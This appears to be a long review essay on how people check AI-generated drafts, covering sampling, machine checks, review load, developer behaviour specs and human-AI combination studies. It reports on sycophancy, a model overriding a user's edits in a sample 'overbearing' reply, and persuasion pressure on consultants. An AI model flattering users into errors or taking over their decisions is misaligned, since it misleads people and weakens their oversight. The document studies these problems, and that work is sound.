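A model can produce a plausible explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in incorrect recommendations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also describes the findings on explanations as conflicting.

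Part of the conflict disappears when we consider how much work an explanation saves the person checking it. Liu and Gao cite research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with mazes. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but checking a drawn path takes seconds because any wall it crosses is obvious. An explanation that is as hard to follow as the original problem doesn't save the checker this work.

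Most explanations of factual claims don't let a reviewer check the answer directly, as a path drawn through a maze does. If GPT-4o explained that Kalai's dissertation title reflects his early work on boosting, the editor would have another plausible sentence to check. A link to the title page would show the editor whether the title is right.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect people's reliance on a model's answers. In the experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions using responses from an invented model called Theta. The researchers prepared the responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity so that they could control these features. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or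 when its explanation contradicted itself.

A source should help an editor more when the link points to the exact passage. A link to a 200-page dissertation leaves the editor to find the passage, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to an AI as its output becomes harder to corroborate. Programmers already use precise links. One participant in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described opening the line of code attached to an AI's comment and forming an independent view of it.

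People may not use evidence even when they have it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians an AI's erroneous classification of patients, along with information that contradicted it. In one experiment a treatment worked equally well for both groups of patients, and in the other it worked for neither. The physicians trusted the classification both times, and in the second experiment they didn't notice that the treatment was useless. The evidence may have been hard to use because they had to combine many patients' outcomes to see that the AI was wrong, whereas an editor can find an error by checking one title page.

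A link can also reassure a reviewer who never opens it. Software can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the source, which rules out an invented quotation. The model still selected the passage, though, and may have left out a correction two pages later. That risk hardly matters for a dissertation title, but a reviewer checking a drug's side effects should search the source herself.

### A second person who starts from scratch

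A second reviewer helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose half of a model's errors are misspelt or invented figures and half break the rules for what counts. At the miss rates from the emissions experiment, 18% for the first kind and 69% for the second, one reviewer would miss about 44% of all errors. If a second reviewer missed errors independently of the first, both would miss about 19% (0.44 × 0.44).

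But the same errors tend to be hard for both reviewers. Calculated separately for each kind of error, the share that both reviewers miss is 3% for the first kind (0.18 × 0.18) and 48% for the second (0.69 × 0.69), or about 25% overall. Nearly all the missed errors would be of the second kind, so the money might be better spent on one reviewer who understands the rules. The overall share would be higher than 25% if both reviewers start from the same draft.

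In independent double work, two people avoid relying on the same draft: one checks the model's version, and the other writes her own from the source. Someone then compares the two. If the versions disagreed at the rate Gartlehner and colleagues found in six systematic reviews, the person comparing them would need to settle only about 2,130 of 9,341 items.

This takes up the second person's time, which the model was supposed to save. It is easier to justify for the main result of a drug trial than for the spelling of an author's surname. A team could restrict it to the few items that would change its conclusions and use a single check for the others.

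### What machine checks let through

Software doesn't get tired, and it can check every statement. Each kind of check compares a draft with only one thing, however, so an error that agrees with that one thing gets through:

| Check | Error it can find | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a citation | A court case that does not exist | A real case that does not support the argument |
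| Applying an ontology's rules | A date of birth for a city | The wrong date of birth for a person |
| Running a software test | A wrong result on a case in the test | A wrong result on a case that nobody thought to test |
| Asking another model | A claim that the second model recognises as false | A mistake that both models share |

The most detailed recent measurements, in *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026), concern ontology rules. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, answered questions about UniProt, a large protein database, by translating each question into a formal query, running it and reporting the result. Software then checked the queries and results against rules from UniProt's ontology.

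The researchers explain the main weakness with an invented example. Someone asks who founded Dublin, and the model's query returns people born in Dublin. The query passes every rule because people can be born in cities, but it answers a different question.

In a test with thousands of errors planted in correct queries, UniProt's rules caught 77% of invented identifiers but only 3% of cases in which one item replaced another of the same type. The rules caught none of the 245 changes of meaning, such as asking for the largest value instead of the smallest.

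The rules caught 60% of all planted errors but only 18.9% of the wrong answers that models had given themselves, and they flagged 16.8% of the models' correct answers. If 250 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the software would flag about 47 wrong answers and 126 right ones. A reviewer who investigated every flag would find an error in about 27% of them, barely more than the 25% she would expect from picking answers at random.

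Many of these false alarms arose because the ontology did not declare every term that the database uses. The ontology also contradicts the database in one field, where it requires decimal numbers but all 139 values are whole numbers. Rules that Orzechowski and colleagues derived from the data raised fewer false alarms, flagging 3.5% of correct answers, but caught only 8.2% of wrong ones. The Cell Ontology's editors may get better results because they write their own rules and can correct them when they fail.

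A language model that read the question along with the query caught all 41 changes of meaning it judged. It could compare what the person asked with what the query did, which no ontology rule can do. Its flags on the models' real answers were also clearly better than chance. But when the original model tried again after reading the judge's objection, it broke more correct answers than it fixed wrong ones. These flags are therefore more useful for prompting a person to check the answer than for instructing a model to rewrite it.

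Liu and Gao tried to make model reviewers trust other software less. Telling them to treat a tool's assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but the improvement did not recur on new code. Checking each claim in a separate step, then showing the model which claims had failed, was more promising. When the tool gave false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points. A second model improved less, and its gain could have been due to chance.

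One of their preliminary results suggests that checklists can make reviewers miss more errors. DeepSeek's chat model judged 10 of 30 pairs of programs correctly without help, but only five or six when it received the tool's findings as a list of points to clear. It declared more programs safe after working through the list. The test was small, and people may use lists better. Still, a reviewer could easily finish a checklist of names, dates and citations and overlook a missing question about pregnancy.

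### What a clean sample proves

Checking a sample costs far less than checking everything, but a small sample often contains no errors even when the package does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 statements are false and a curator draws some at random. The chance that the first is true is 980 in 1,000. If it is, 979 of the remaining 999 are true, and so on. For a sample of ten, the chance of seeing no false statement is

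980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 971/991 ≈ 0.82

For a sample of 100, the same multiplication continues to 881/901 and gives about 0.12. The curator would draw a sample with no errors 82% of the time if she checked ten statements and 12% of the time if she checked 100. She would have to check about 140 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

These figures assume she recognises every error she sees. If she misses 40% of them, her chance of finding no errors in a sample of 100 rises from 12% to about 29%. But checking only a sample leaves her more time for each statement, which should lower her miss rate.

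If ten statements sampled from a large package all prove correct, about 26% of the package could still be false, because at that error rate one sample of ten in every 20 would contain no errors. If 100 sampled statements all prove correct, the corresponding limit is about 3%. Ten checks are enough to expose a package with very many errors, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a package is good enough for a hospital.

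Approval by package therefore needs a rule for what happens after the sample. One simple rule is to accept the package if the sample is clean and to check everything if it isn't. With 20 errors in 1,000 statements and a curator who misses nothing, the rule gives these averages:

| Size of first sample | Statements checked | Errors published |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 190 | about 16 |
| 100 | about 890 | about 2 |

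Checking the larger sample removes most of the errors mainly because it usually leads to a full check. When the curator has no time for a full check, finding an error in the sample helps only if she is free to reject the whole package.

She should also decide beforehand how many errors she can accept. A package in which 2% of the Wikipedia links are wrong might be fine, and she would waste most of a week if she checked them all because of one bad link. For drug doses, no sample of practical size could show that the error rate is low enough, so the pharmacist still has to check every dose.

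Random sampling may also miss clustered errors. If all 20 false statements concern one rare disease, a sample spread over every subject will probably include few or none of them. Drawing separate samples for new subjects, unusual sources and low-confidence statements would make such a cluster easier to find.

### When drafts arrive faster than people can read them

All these remedies except sampling take more of a reviewer's time or money, and models give her more to review. A curator who reviews for six hours a day and spends five minutes on each statement can check 72 a day. If a model produces 500 a day, she can leave 428 unchecked or check all 500 at about 43 seconds each.

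In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 code changes proposed by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, mainly Cursor and then Claude Code.

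| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one other person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that AI software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. If the shares in the table and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting period, the number of changes that went through with no human review rose about ninefold.

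The damage was not obvious. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and soon after a change labelled as AI-written, they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature. The AI reviewers may have caught enough errors to compensate, or the lost human reviews may have been catching little. The damage may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues had no direct data on defects, system failures or how hard the code will be to maintain.

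The study is observational and covers one company that was unusually keen on AI. Light review is also less risky for code than for a biography or a prescription, because automatic tests can run the code before release and engineers can often reverse a bad change within minutes.

Public software projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research code on GitHub, where the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and that share stayed steady. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors probably account for much of it.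 Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", who presumably run many AI agents at once, the share of changes reviewed by a second person fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, using AI for review did not appear to remove programmers' difficulty with the volume of changes. This is only a correlation, and interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI because they already have too much to review.

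He and colleagues recommend planning review capacity as carefully as writing capacity. A company would set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that nobody reads. A database could also limit how many proposals the model submits each day. If its curators can properly check only 72 of 500 statements, the other 428 can remain proposals, and the curators can start with the statements that would do the most harm if wrong.

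## How should the model behave if the person is to decide?

Most remedies for missed errors require more work from the reviewer. Another approach is to change how the model drafts and replies, so that she can spend her few minutes on the statements that need a decision.

### What a reviewer needs from a draft

Suppose the encyclopedia editor gives a model two documents about Adam Kalai, a university web page and a conference biography, and asks for a short entry. Ordinary prose would blend what the documents contain with whatever the model adds, all in the same assured tone. A draft that left the decisions to her might look like this instead:

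| Part of the entry | What the draft shows | What the editor does |
|---|---|---|
| University | Carnegie Mellon, with the exact line from the university's page | Compares the line with the page |
| Year of the dissertation | 2001 or 2002, because the two documents differ | Finds out which is right |
| Title of the dissertation | Blank, because neither document gives it | Looks for the title page |

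This draft correctly marks the year as the uncertain detail. The model could also propose a title from its training, as long as the draft marked the title as an unsourced proposal.

When the model leaves a blank, it should give the reason. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rule-based software, separates four results: a failed request, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement and an unknown answer. If the documents don't contain the title, the editor has to look elsewhere, but if a file failed to open, she only has to try again.

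Software can easily check whether a quotation is exact, but a strict check can reject good answers. One of the catalogue's designs accepts a fact only if the model's supporting quotation appears word for word in the source. With a small open model of 8 billion parameters, the check rejected correct values, and the results were worse than the model's unfiltered answers (45% against 60%). A fact may still be true when its quotation fails the check, so a failure is a reason to look at the source.

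The editor also needs to hear when she appears to be wrong. That depends on how the model responds to disagreement, so no layout can ensure it.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public, formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version had a section called "Seek the truth together". According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda.

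That version also addressed sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* quotes the aim that a model should behave like "a firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie", "Don't be sycophantic" and "Avoid overstepping" as user-level rules, which a user could override. "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the lowest level. This matters to a curator because a company could ask for confident prose without qualifications, which would remove the signs of doubt that its reviewers need.

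OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. In October 2025 it added a section discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A curator who asks for an entry based on a wrong date is giving the model a false premise.

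The latest revision, of 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, also records a change to GPT-6 on the same day that made its replies more concise and less flattering for people on ChatGPT's free plan or the cheaper Go plan. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change.

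In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparable document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to express no more or less confidence than the evidence supports, and to avoid even the white lies that many people consider harmless. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' ability to reach their own conclusions, partly because a model that talks to so many people could make their opinions more alike.

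The two companies agree on most of what a curator would want, including honesty, visible uncertainty and respect for the user's judgement. They differ mainly in how firmly they state these principles. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule, whereas the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec let users set aside the rule against lying. The practical difference may be small, since both companies allow fiction and role-play.

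OpenAI and Anthropic also approach dependence differently. OpenAI's October 2025 section covers emotional reliance and people's ties to the wider world. Anthropic's test, whether people would approve of their reliance if they thought about it, fits knowledge work better. A pharmacist might be happy to rely on a model to format her replies but alarmed to find that she no longer opens the drug reference.

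A company's models may not follow the rules it publishes. OpenAI tested its own models against the Spec's rules for text and found that the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance. A model could score well overall and still agree too readily with a user's mistakes.

### Deferring and pressing

A model that defers to the editor will confirm her mistakes, and training may encourage this. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several leading models and traced part of it to the human ratings used in training. People tended to rate replies that matched their expectations above accurate ones, and models trained on those ratings can acquire the same preference.

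A model that presses its view can take over the decision, so training models to disagree more is a risky way to correct deference. GPT-4's "persuasion bombing" of management consultants came close to taking over their decisions. A developer who measures only how often a model gives way to users could lower that number by making the model stubborn.

What matters is whether the disagreement gives the person something she can check. Suppose the editor has uploaded the title page of Kalai's dissertation, which is dated 2001. She then tells the model that he finished in 2002 and asks it to correct the entry. It could reply in at least three ways:

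| Manner | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deferential | "You're right, thank you. I've changed the year to 2002." | The entry is wrong, and she may think the model has confirmed the date |
| Overbearing | "That is incorrect. He finished in 2001. I've kept the right year and reworded the paragraph to avoid confusion." | The year is right, but the model has made the decision and changed text she didn't ask it to change |
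| Useful | "The title page you uploaded gives 2001, so I haven't changed the entry yet. Does 2002 come from another source? If you still want 2002, I'll enter it and note the conflict." | She can settle the question by looking at one page |

The overbearing reply gives the correct date, but GPT-4o gave the wrong one, 2002, when Kalai and colleagues asked it about the dissertation. If the editor had been right and the model wrong, the same overbearing manner would have put a false date into the encyclopedia. The useful reply works whether or not the model is right, because it relies on the title page rather than the model's confidence.

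Without the title page, the model should be more modest. It could reply that 2001 is its best guess from training, that it has no source for the date, and that the university's library catalogue would probably show the correct one. It should also ask the editor where she got 2002, which is more useful than offering a competing date because hers may have come from another model.

If she has seen the title page and still wants 2002, the model should make the change and record the conflict. Repeating the objection would give her no new evidence. For a drug dose, recording the conflict is too weak a safeguard, so the hospital's software could require a second pharmacist to review the conflict before anyone acts on the figure.

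### Caution that disappears when someone wants advice

A model can also defer to the purpose of a request when the user has not claimed anything false. In June 2026 Okumura published a test of what he calls causal caution, which means not claiming that one thing causes another when the evidence is insufficient.

The test used six invented cases about companies and generative AI. In one, companies that had adopted AI had cut their labour costs by 15% on average, but their size or industry could explain the difference. Okumura gave each case to four models twenty times, asking ten times for an academic examination of the data "from the perspective of causal relationships" and ten times for management advice. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause or the lack of a comparison group.

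In a second experiment, he asked for the advice again and then asked the model to reconsider each reply from the perspective of causal relationships. The table shows the share of cautious replies.

| Model | Academic request | Request for advice | Advice after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 100% |
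| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

In the one case where the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, 34 of 40 replies gave cautious advice. In the other five cases, where the user wanted a recommendation or help explaining one, only 1 of 200 replies did. This suggests that managers who have already decided what to do, and who arguably need the warning most, are the least likely to get it. But Okumura noticed the pattern only afterwards, and one case isn't enough to separate the effect of the question from that of the subject.

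The models could produce the right warnings, since they did so when asked. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from a tendency to please the user. The academic request mentioned causal relationships and the request for advice didn't, so part of the gap is due to the models following instructions. A neutral request, such as asking what the data show, would have been a fairer comparison.

The evidence was also weak in all six cases, so a model that doubted everything would have scored 100%. The follow-up may therefore have prompted good judgement, or only doubt. A test that included cases with strong evidence, such as a well-run randomised trial, would show whether the models still recommended caution. Claude Opus 4.7 did the scoring, although it was also one of the models tested. Okumura scored 50 of Claude's own replies without seeing the marks Claude had given them, and agreed with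 90% of those marks.

The follow-up is only one sentence for a manager to type, so it is worth trying. It would be better still if the software sent it automatically and showed her the advice and the objections together, because reading the recommendation first may anchor her. Okumura suggests a similar arrangement, in which one AI agent makes proposals and another audits their causal claims, but did not test it.

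### CoWriter: one paragraph at a time

Some designers build these behaviours into the steps of the work, so that they depend less on the model's manner. CoWriter, which Amar, Lieber and colleagues (2026), in *COWRITER*, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, is a system for writing long texts from supplied sources. It borrows its steps from research on how people write together:

1. The model asks about the topic, purpose, readers, sources and limits such as length, and the user confirms the goal.
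2. It proposes 5 to 12 angles, each linked to a source, and asks for the user's own views and experience.
3. The user and the model agree on an outline.
4. For the next paragraph, the model suggests three to six points and asks which to emphasise, add or skip. It then drafts that paragraph and links its claims to passages in the sources.
5. The user reviews the paragraph. The model's instructions forbid it to draft another until the user has signed off.
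6. After copyediting, a second AI agent reviews the text. It sees the document, the goal and the sources but not the conversation, so the earlier discussion can't influence it.

The instructions leave decisions about content to the user. The model must ask before it changes the thesis, deletes more than a paragraph or removes a key claim. It may fix typos and make small improvements to clarity without asking.

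The model is instructed to stop after each paragraph, but the software does not enforce the stop. The user's requests also take priority over the steps, so an impatient user can ask for everything at once. In an example from Amar and colleagues, the document has reached 1,150 words while an internal reminder still lists sections that the user has not reviewed.

Fourteen graduate students tested CoWriter by writing two blog posts each on everyday topics, such as smartphones and family life, with ten research papers as sources for each post. They wrote one post with CoWriter and the other with an ordinary chat and document window that used the same Claude model.

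| Measure | CoWriter | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found it more engaging | 11 | 2 |
| Students who found it less mentally demanding | 9 | 3 |
| Students more willing to publish the post under their name | 11 | 1 |
| Share of the model's questions and suggestions that got a direct response | 57% | 47% |
| Average length of a session | 62 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Automatic score for citations (F1) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

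The results suggest that frequent stops need not annoy people or slow them down. Outside readers also found the CoWriter posts more fluent and interesting. But the study did not measure how many errors the students caught, and the students were much more willing to put their names to the CoWriter posts even though both sets had the same citation score. Their willingness may be justified, because the CoWriter posts expressed more of their own ideas. It may also be a form of customisation bias, in which people trust a draft because they helped to shape it.

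CoWriter's links made checking easier. They led to passages of 205 tokens on average, perhaps 150 words, compared with 12,754 tokens for the ordinary system's links. A student could read the shorter passage in under a minute, but Amar and colleagues don't report how often anyone read the linked passages.

### ABDA-NL: a logic engine decides what follows

In CoWriter, a language model still writes every argument the user has to judge. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) moves the reasoning from the model to a logic engine, a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input.

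One of its built-in examples is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a lawsuit over who owned a baseball. The engine holds facts, assumptions and rules. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule makes an exception if his testimony was inconsistent. The engine builds every argument that the rules allow, works out which arguments defeat which, and labels each conclusion accepted, rejected or undecided. A user can see which labels would change if an assumption were suspended before deciding whether to suspend it.

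The language model has two jobs. When a user asks a question about the case:

1. The software selects passages from the case documents and adds the engine's current labels.
2. The model answers. Its instructions are to repeat the engine's labels, quote the documents word for word and name the file each quotation comes from.
3. The server compares every quotation with the passages it supplied, and checks the citations too.
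4. If the answer fails, the model gets one more attempt. If that fails as well, the user sees a short notice instead of an answer.

The model also turns plain English into formal rules. Software rejects a proposal that has the wrong form or refers to a rule that doesn't exist, and abandons the request after three failed attempts. A second call to a model can add comments, for instance that the formal rule doesn't match the request, but can't block the proposal. The user then sees the proposal both as an English sentence and in formal notation, and can refine, cancel or apply it. Once the user applies a rule, the engine recalculates every label.

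Bowers and colleagues admit a model to the service only if it repeatedly passes a set of test questions and rule-writing tasks without a failure. Every quotation must appear in the documents, and every label the model reports must match the engine's. This standard is demanding, but it tests only the model. No experiment yet shows how often users notice that a proposed rule differs from what they meant, and the tool is for people who would rather not read the formal notation.

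The engine determines only what follows from the rules and facts, not whether they are true. If a user approves a false statement about Popov's testimony, the engine will still draw valid inferences from it.

The person can also have a smaller role. With a user's permission, AI agents such as Claude Code can use ABDA-NL. The server never applies a proposal by itself, but the agent can review and apply it. A person who wants the final decision would have to limit the agent to reading.

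### Model as Author: a checked draft is only a recommendation

"Model as Author", one of the thirteen designs in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, suits organisations that want a model to write rules that software will later apply to many cases. One wrong draft could therefore affect thousands of decisions. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of an expenses policy: "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt."

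1. The model receives the policy sentence and a list of permitted terms, and drafts a formal rule.
2. A checking program tests whether the rule is well formed and stays within its permitted subject. It then tries the rule on a copy of the system, using cases that the model has not seen.
3. If the rule fails, the model receives the checker's message and tries again. In the example it has three attempts in all, and the process stops early if the same error recurs.
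4. If the rule passes, the system marks it "adoptable". This is only a recommendation.
5. A person adopts the rule, edits it or refuses it.

In five trial runs, the model always wrote a rule that passed all six hidden cases, three times on the first attempt and twice after one correction. The wording of the error message made a large difference. The first correction worked in 5 of 10 runs when the message named the missing punctuation mark, and in 10 of 10 when it explained how to fix the line. In a larger test, with 36 drafts for 12 policies, explanatory messages raised successful repairs from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15.

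These figures show that the model could satisfy the checker, but not how often a person then refused a bad rule, or whether the label "adoptable" made anyone less careful, as a green light on a wrong recommendation might.

The check also can't find a mistake that none of its cases covers. Suppose the model writes a rule that requires a receipt for claims of 500 francs or more. The policy says "above 500", so the rule is wrong for a claim of exactly 500. If the hidden cases are for 40, 200, 499, 501, 800 and 2,000 francs, the rule passes all six. A person who reads the rule beside the policy has a good chance of noticing the difference, particularly if the system also lists the tested amounts, so she can see that 500 is missing.

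## Should the person keep the last word when the model is more often right?

A reviewer makes a draft worse if she adds more errors than she removes. When a model makes many errors, she will usually remove more than she adds. As the model improves, she has fewer errors to remove and more correct statements that she might wrongly change, so at some point her review could make the draft worse.

### When does review reduce errors?

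The answer depends on three quantities:

- e, the share of the model's statements that are wrong;
- d, the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects;
- f, the share of correct statements that she replaces with wrong ones.

She leaves e(1 − d) of the statements wrong because she missed the error, and makes another (1 − e)f wrong herself. The reader therefore gets

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

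Without her, the error rate would be e. Her review helps only if e·d, the errors she removes, exceeds (1 − e)·f, the errors she adds. Suppose she corrects half of the model's errors (d = 0.5) and spoils one correct statement in fifty (f = 0.02):

| Model's error rate | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 3.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
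| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The break-even point is f/(d + f), or about 3.8%. Below that, this reviewer does more harm than good.

The calculation assumes that d and f stay the same as the model improves, which is unlikely. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, and a better model may make mainly errors that are hard to spot. If d fell to 0.3, the break-even point would rise to about 6%. But a reviewer who trusts the model more may also change less, which lowers f. If she had to find a source before making any change, and this lowered f to 0.002, review would help whenever the model was wrong more than about 0.4% of the time. Requiring a source may therefore do more to keep review worthwhile than asking her to be more vigilant.

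The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. At a model error rate of 2%, the reviewer adds about twice as many errors as she removes, so her review is still worthwhile if the errors she removes are more than twice as harmful as the ones she adds. A pharmacist who catches tenfold overdoses and occasionally misspells a brand name easily meets that condition. The formula leaves out the time she spends reviewing and the separate argument that somebody must answer for the text.

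*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in enough detail to estimate all three quantities. Each of 192 people answered four hard questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and could question GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, before giving a final answer. When asked directly, the model had got exactly one of each person's four questions wrong, so e was 25%. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong, which makes d about 38%. They were right 71% of the time overall, so they must have given wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the model had got right.

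The reviewers' final error rate was 29%, compared with 25% for the model. Review by people like these would help only if the model were wrong more than about 32% of the time. But they were not experts, and before consulting the model they had been right only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results are a fairly direct test of whether giving people the last word improves performance.

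The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in October 2026. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 of those results included how the AI performed on its own. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

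| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually improved people's work, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but adding a person lowered performance when the AI was better (−0.54).

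One of the experiments shows this split clearly because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. The AI identified birds correctly 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. When the task was to tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, the AI was again right about 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, which in the formula means a higher d and a lower f.

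These results apply better to approving proposals than to writing with a model. About 85% of the 2024 results came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Combinations of person and model did somewhat better in tasks that involved creating something, but their gain over the better of the two working alone (+0.19) could be due to chance.

The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that most ignored ways of helping participants learn, such as telling them whether they had been right. There was tentative evidence that studies giving such feedback had better results. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also got feedback, and with losses when they didn't. Curators also seldom get feedback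 unless someone rechecks their decisions and tells them the results.

### Sixteen disputed labels

Researchers usually score a model against people's judgements, which is a problem when the model may be more accurate. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at Amazon. Four annotators labelled 973 pairs of concepts according to whether the first was essential for the second, as verbal communication is for mentoring. All four agreed on only 22% of the pairs. They then spent about 50 hours discussing the labels and settled on the stricter test of whether the first concept was always necessary.

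Measured against the final labels, the annotators' first attempts had an F1 of 0.68. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, reached 0.97.

Claude had an advantage in this comparison. The annotators made their first attempts before anyone had agreed on what "essential" meant, whereas Claude received detailed instructions and 200 examples labelled under the agreed definition. With a one-sentence instruction and no examples, Claude scored 0.76. The 0.97 may also overstate how well Claude did. If the paper's breakdown of agreements and disagreements describes the same run, Claude's F1 was 0.97 for the pairs labelled "not required" but only about 0.87 for those labelled "required".

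Claude and the final labels disagreed on 16 of the 324 pairs in that breakdown. The original annotators reviewed those 16 with Claude's reasoning in front of them and sided with Claude every time. Claude may well have been right, but anchoring could produce the same result, because the annotators read a detailed argument for one side. They also didn't re-examine the 308 pairs on which they and Claude had agreed, so any mistake they shared would have gone uncorrected. A fairer test would give new experts the reasons for both labels without saying which came from Claude, and include some of the agreed pairs.

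Claude placed each pair on a five-step scale from "always necessary" to "not necessary". All 16 disputes were among the 134 pairs in the top two steps, so experts could have skipped the other 190 without missing a known dispute. Itoku and colleagues recommend a similar policy of accepting the model's confident answers automatically and sending the ambiguous ones to experts, but they did not test it.

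### Dividing the fact-checking

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did test such a division. In 2024 they paid members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with bonuses for accuracy. Participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true.

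The first round, with 1,501 people, measured how accurate participants were at each level of the model's confidence. When the model's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their judgment improved accuracy. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed the model. The researchers used these results to design five arrangements, which they tested on new participants. The table shows four of them, with the model's own accuracy for comparison.

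| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the model's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, after seeing the estimate | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people who don't see the estimate | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people who see the estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements worked best, and showing people the model's estimate for the uncertain ones made almost no difference. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about radiologists. Unless radiologists can learn to use AI's predictions better, the best design gives a case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

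The fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence in their own judgement, not automation bias. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Automation bias lowers d because people accept the model's errors, while overconfidence raises f because they reject its correct answers. A remedy for one could worsen the other, so these participants might have done even worse if they had been warned to distrust the model.

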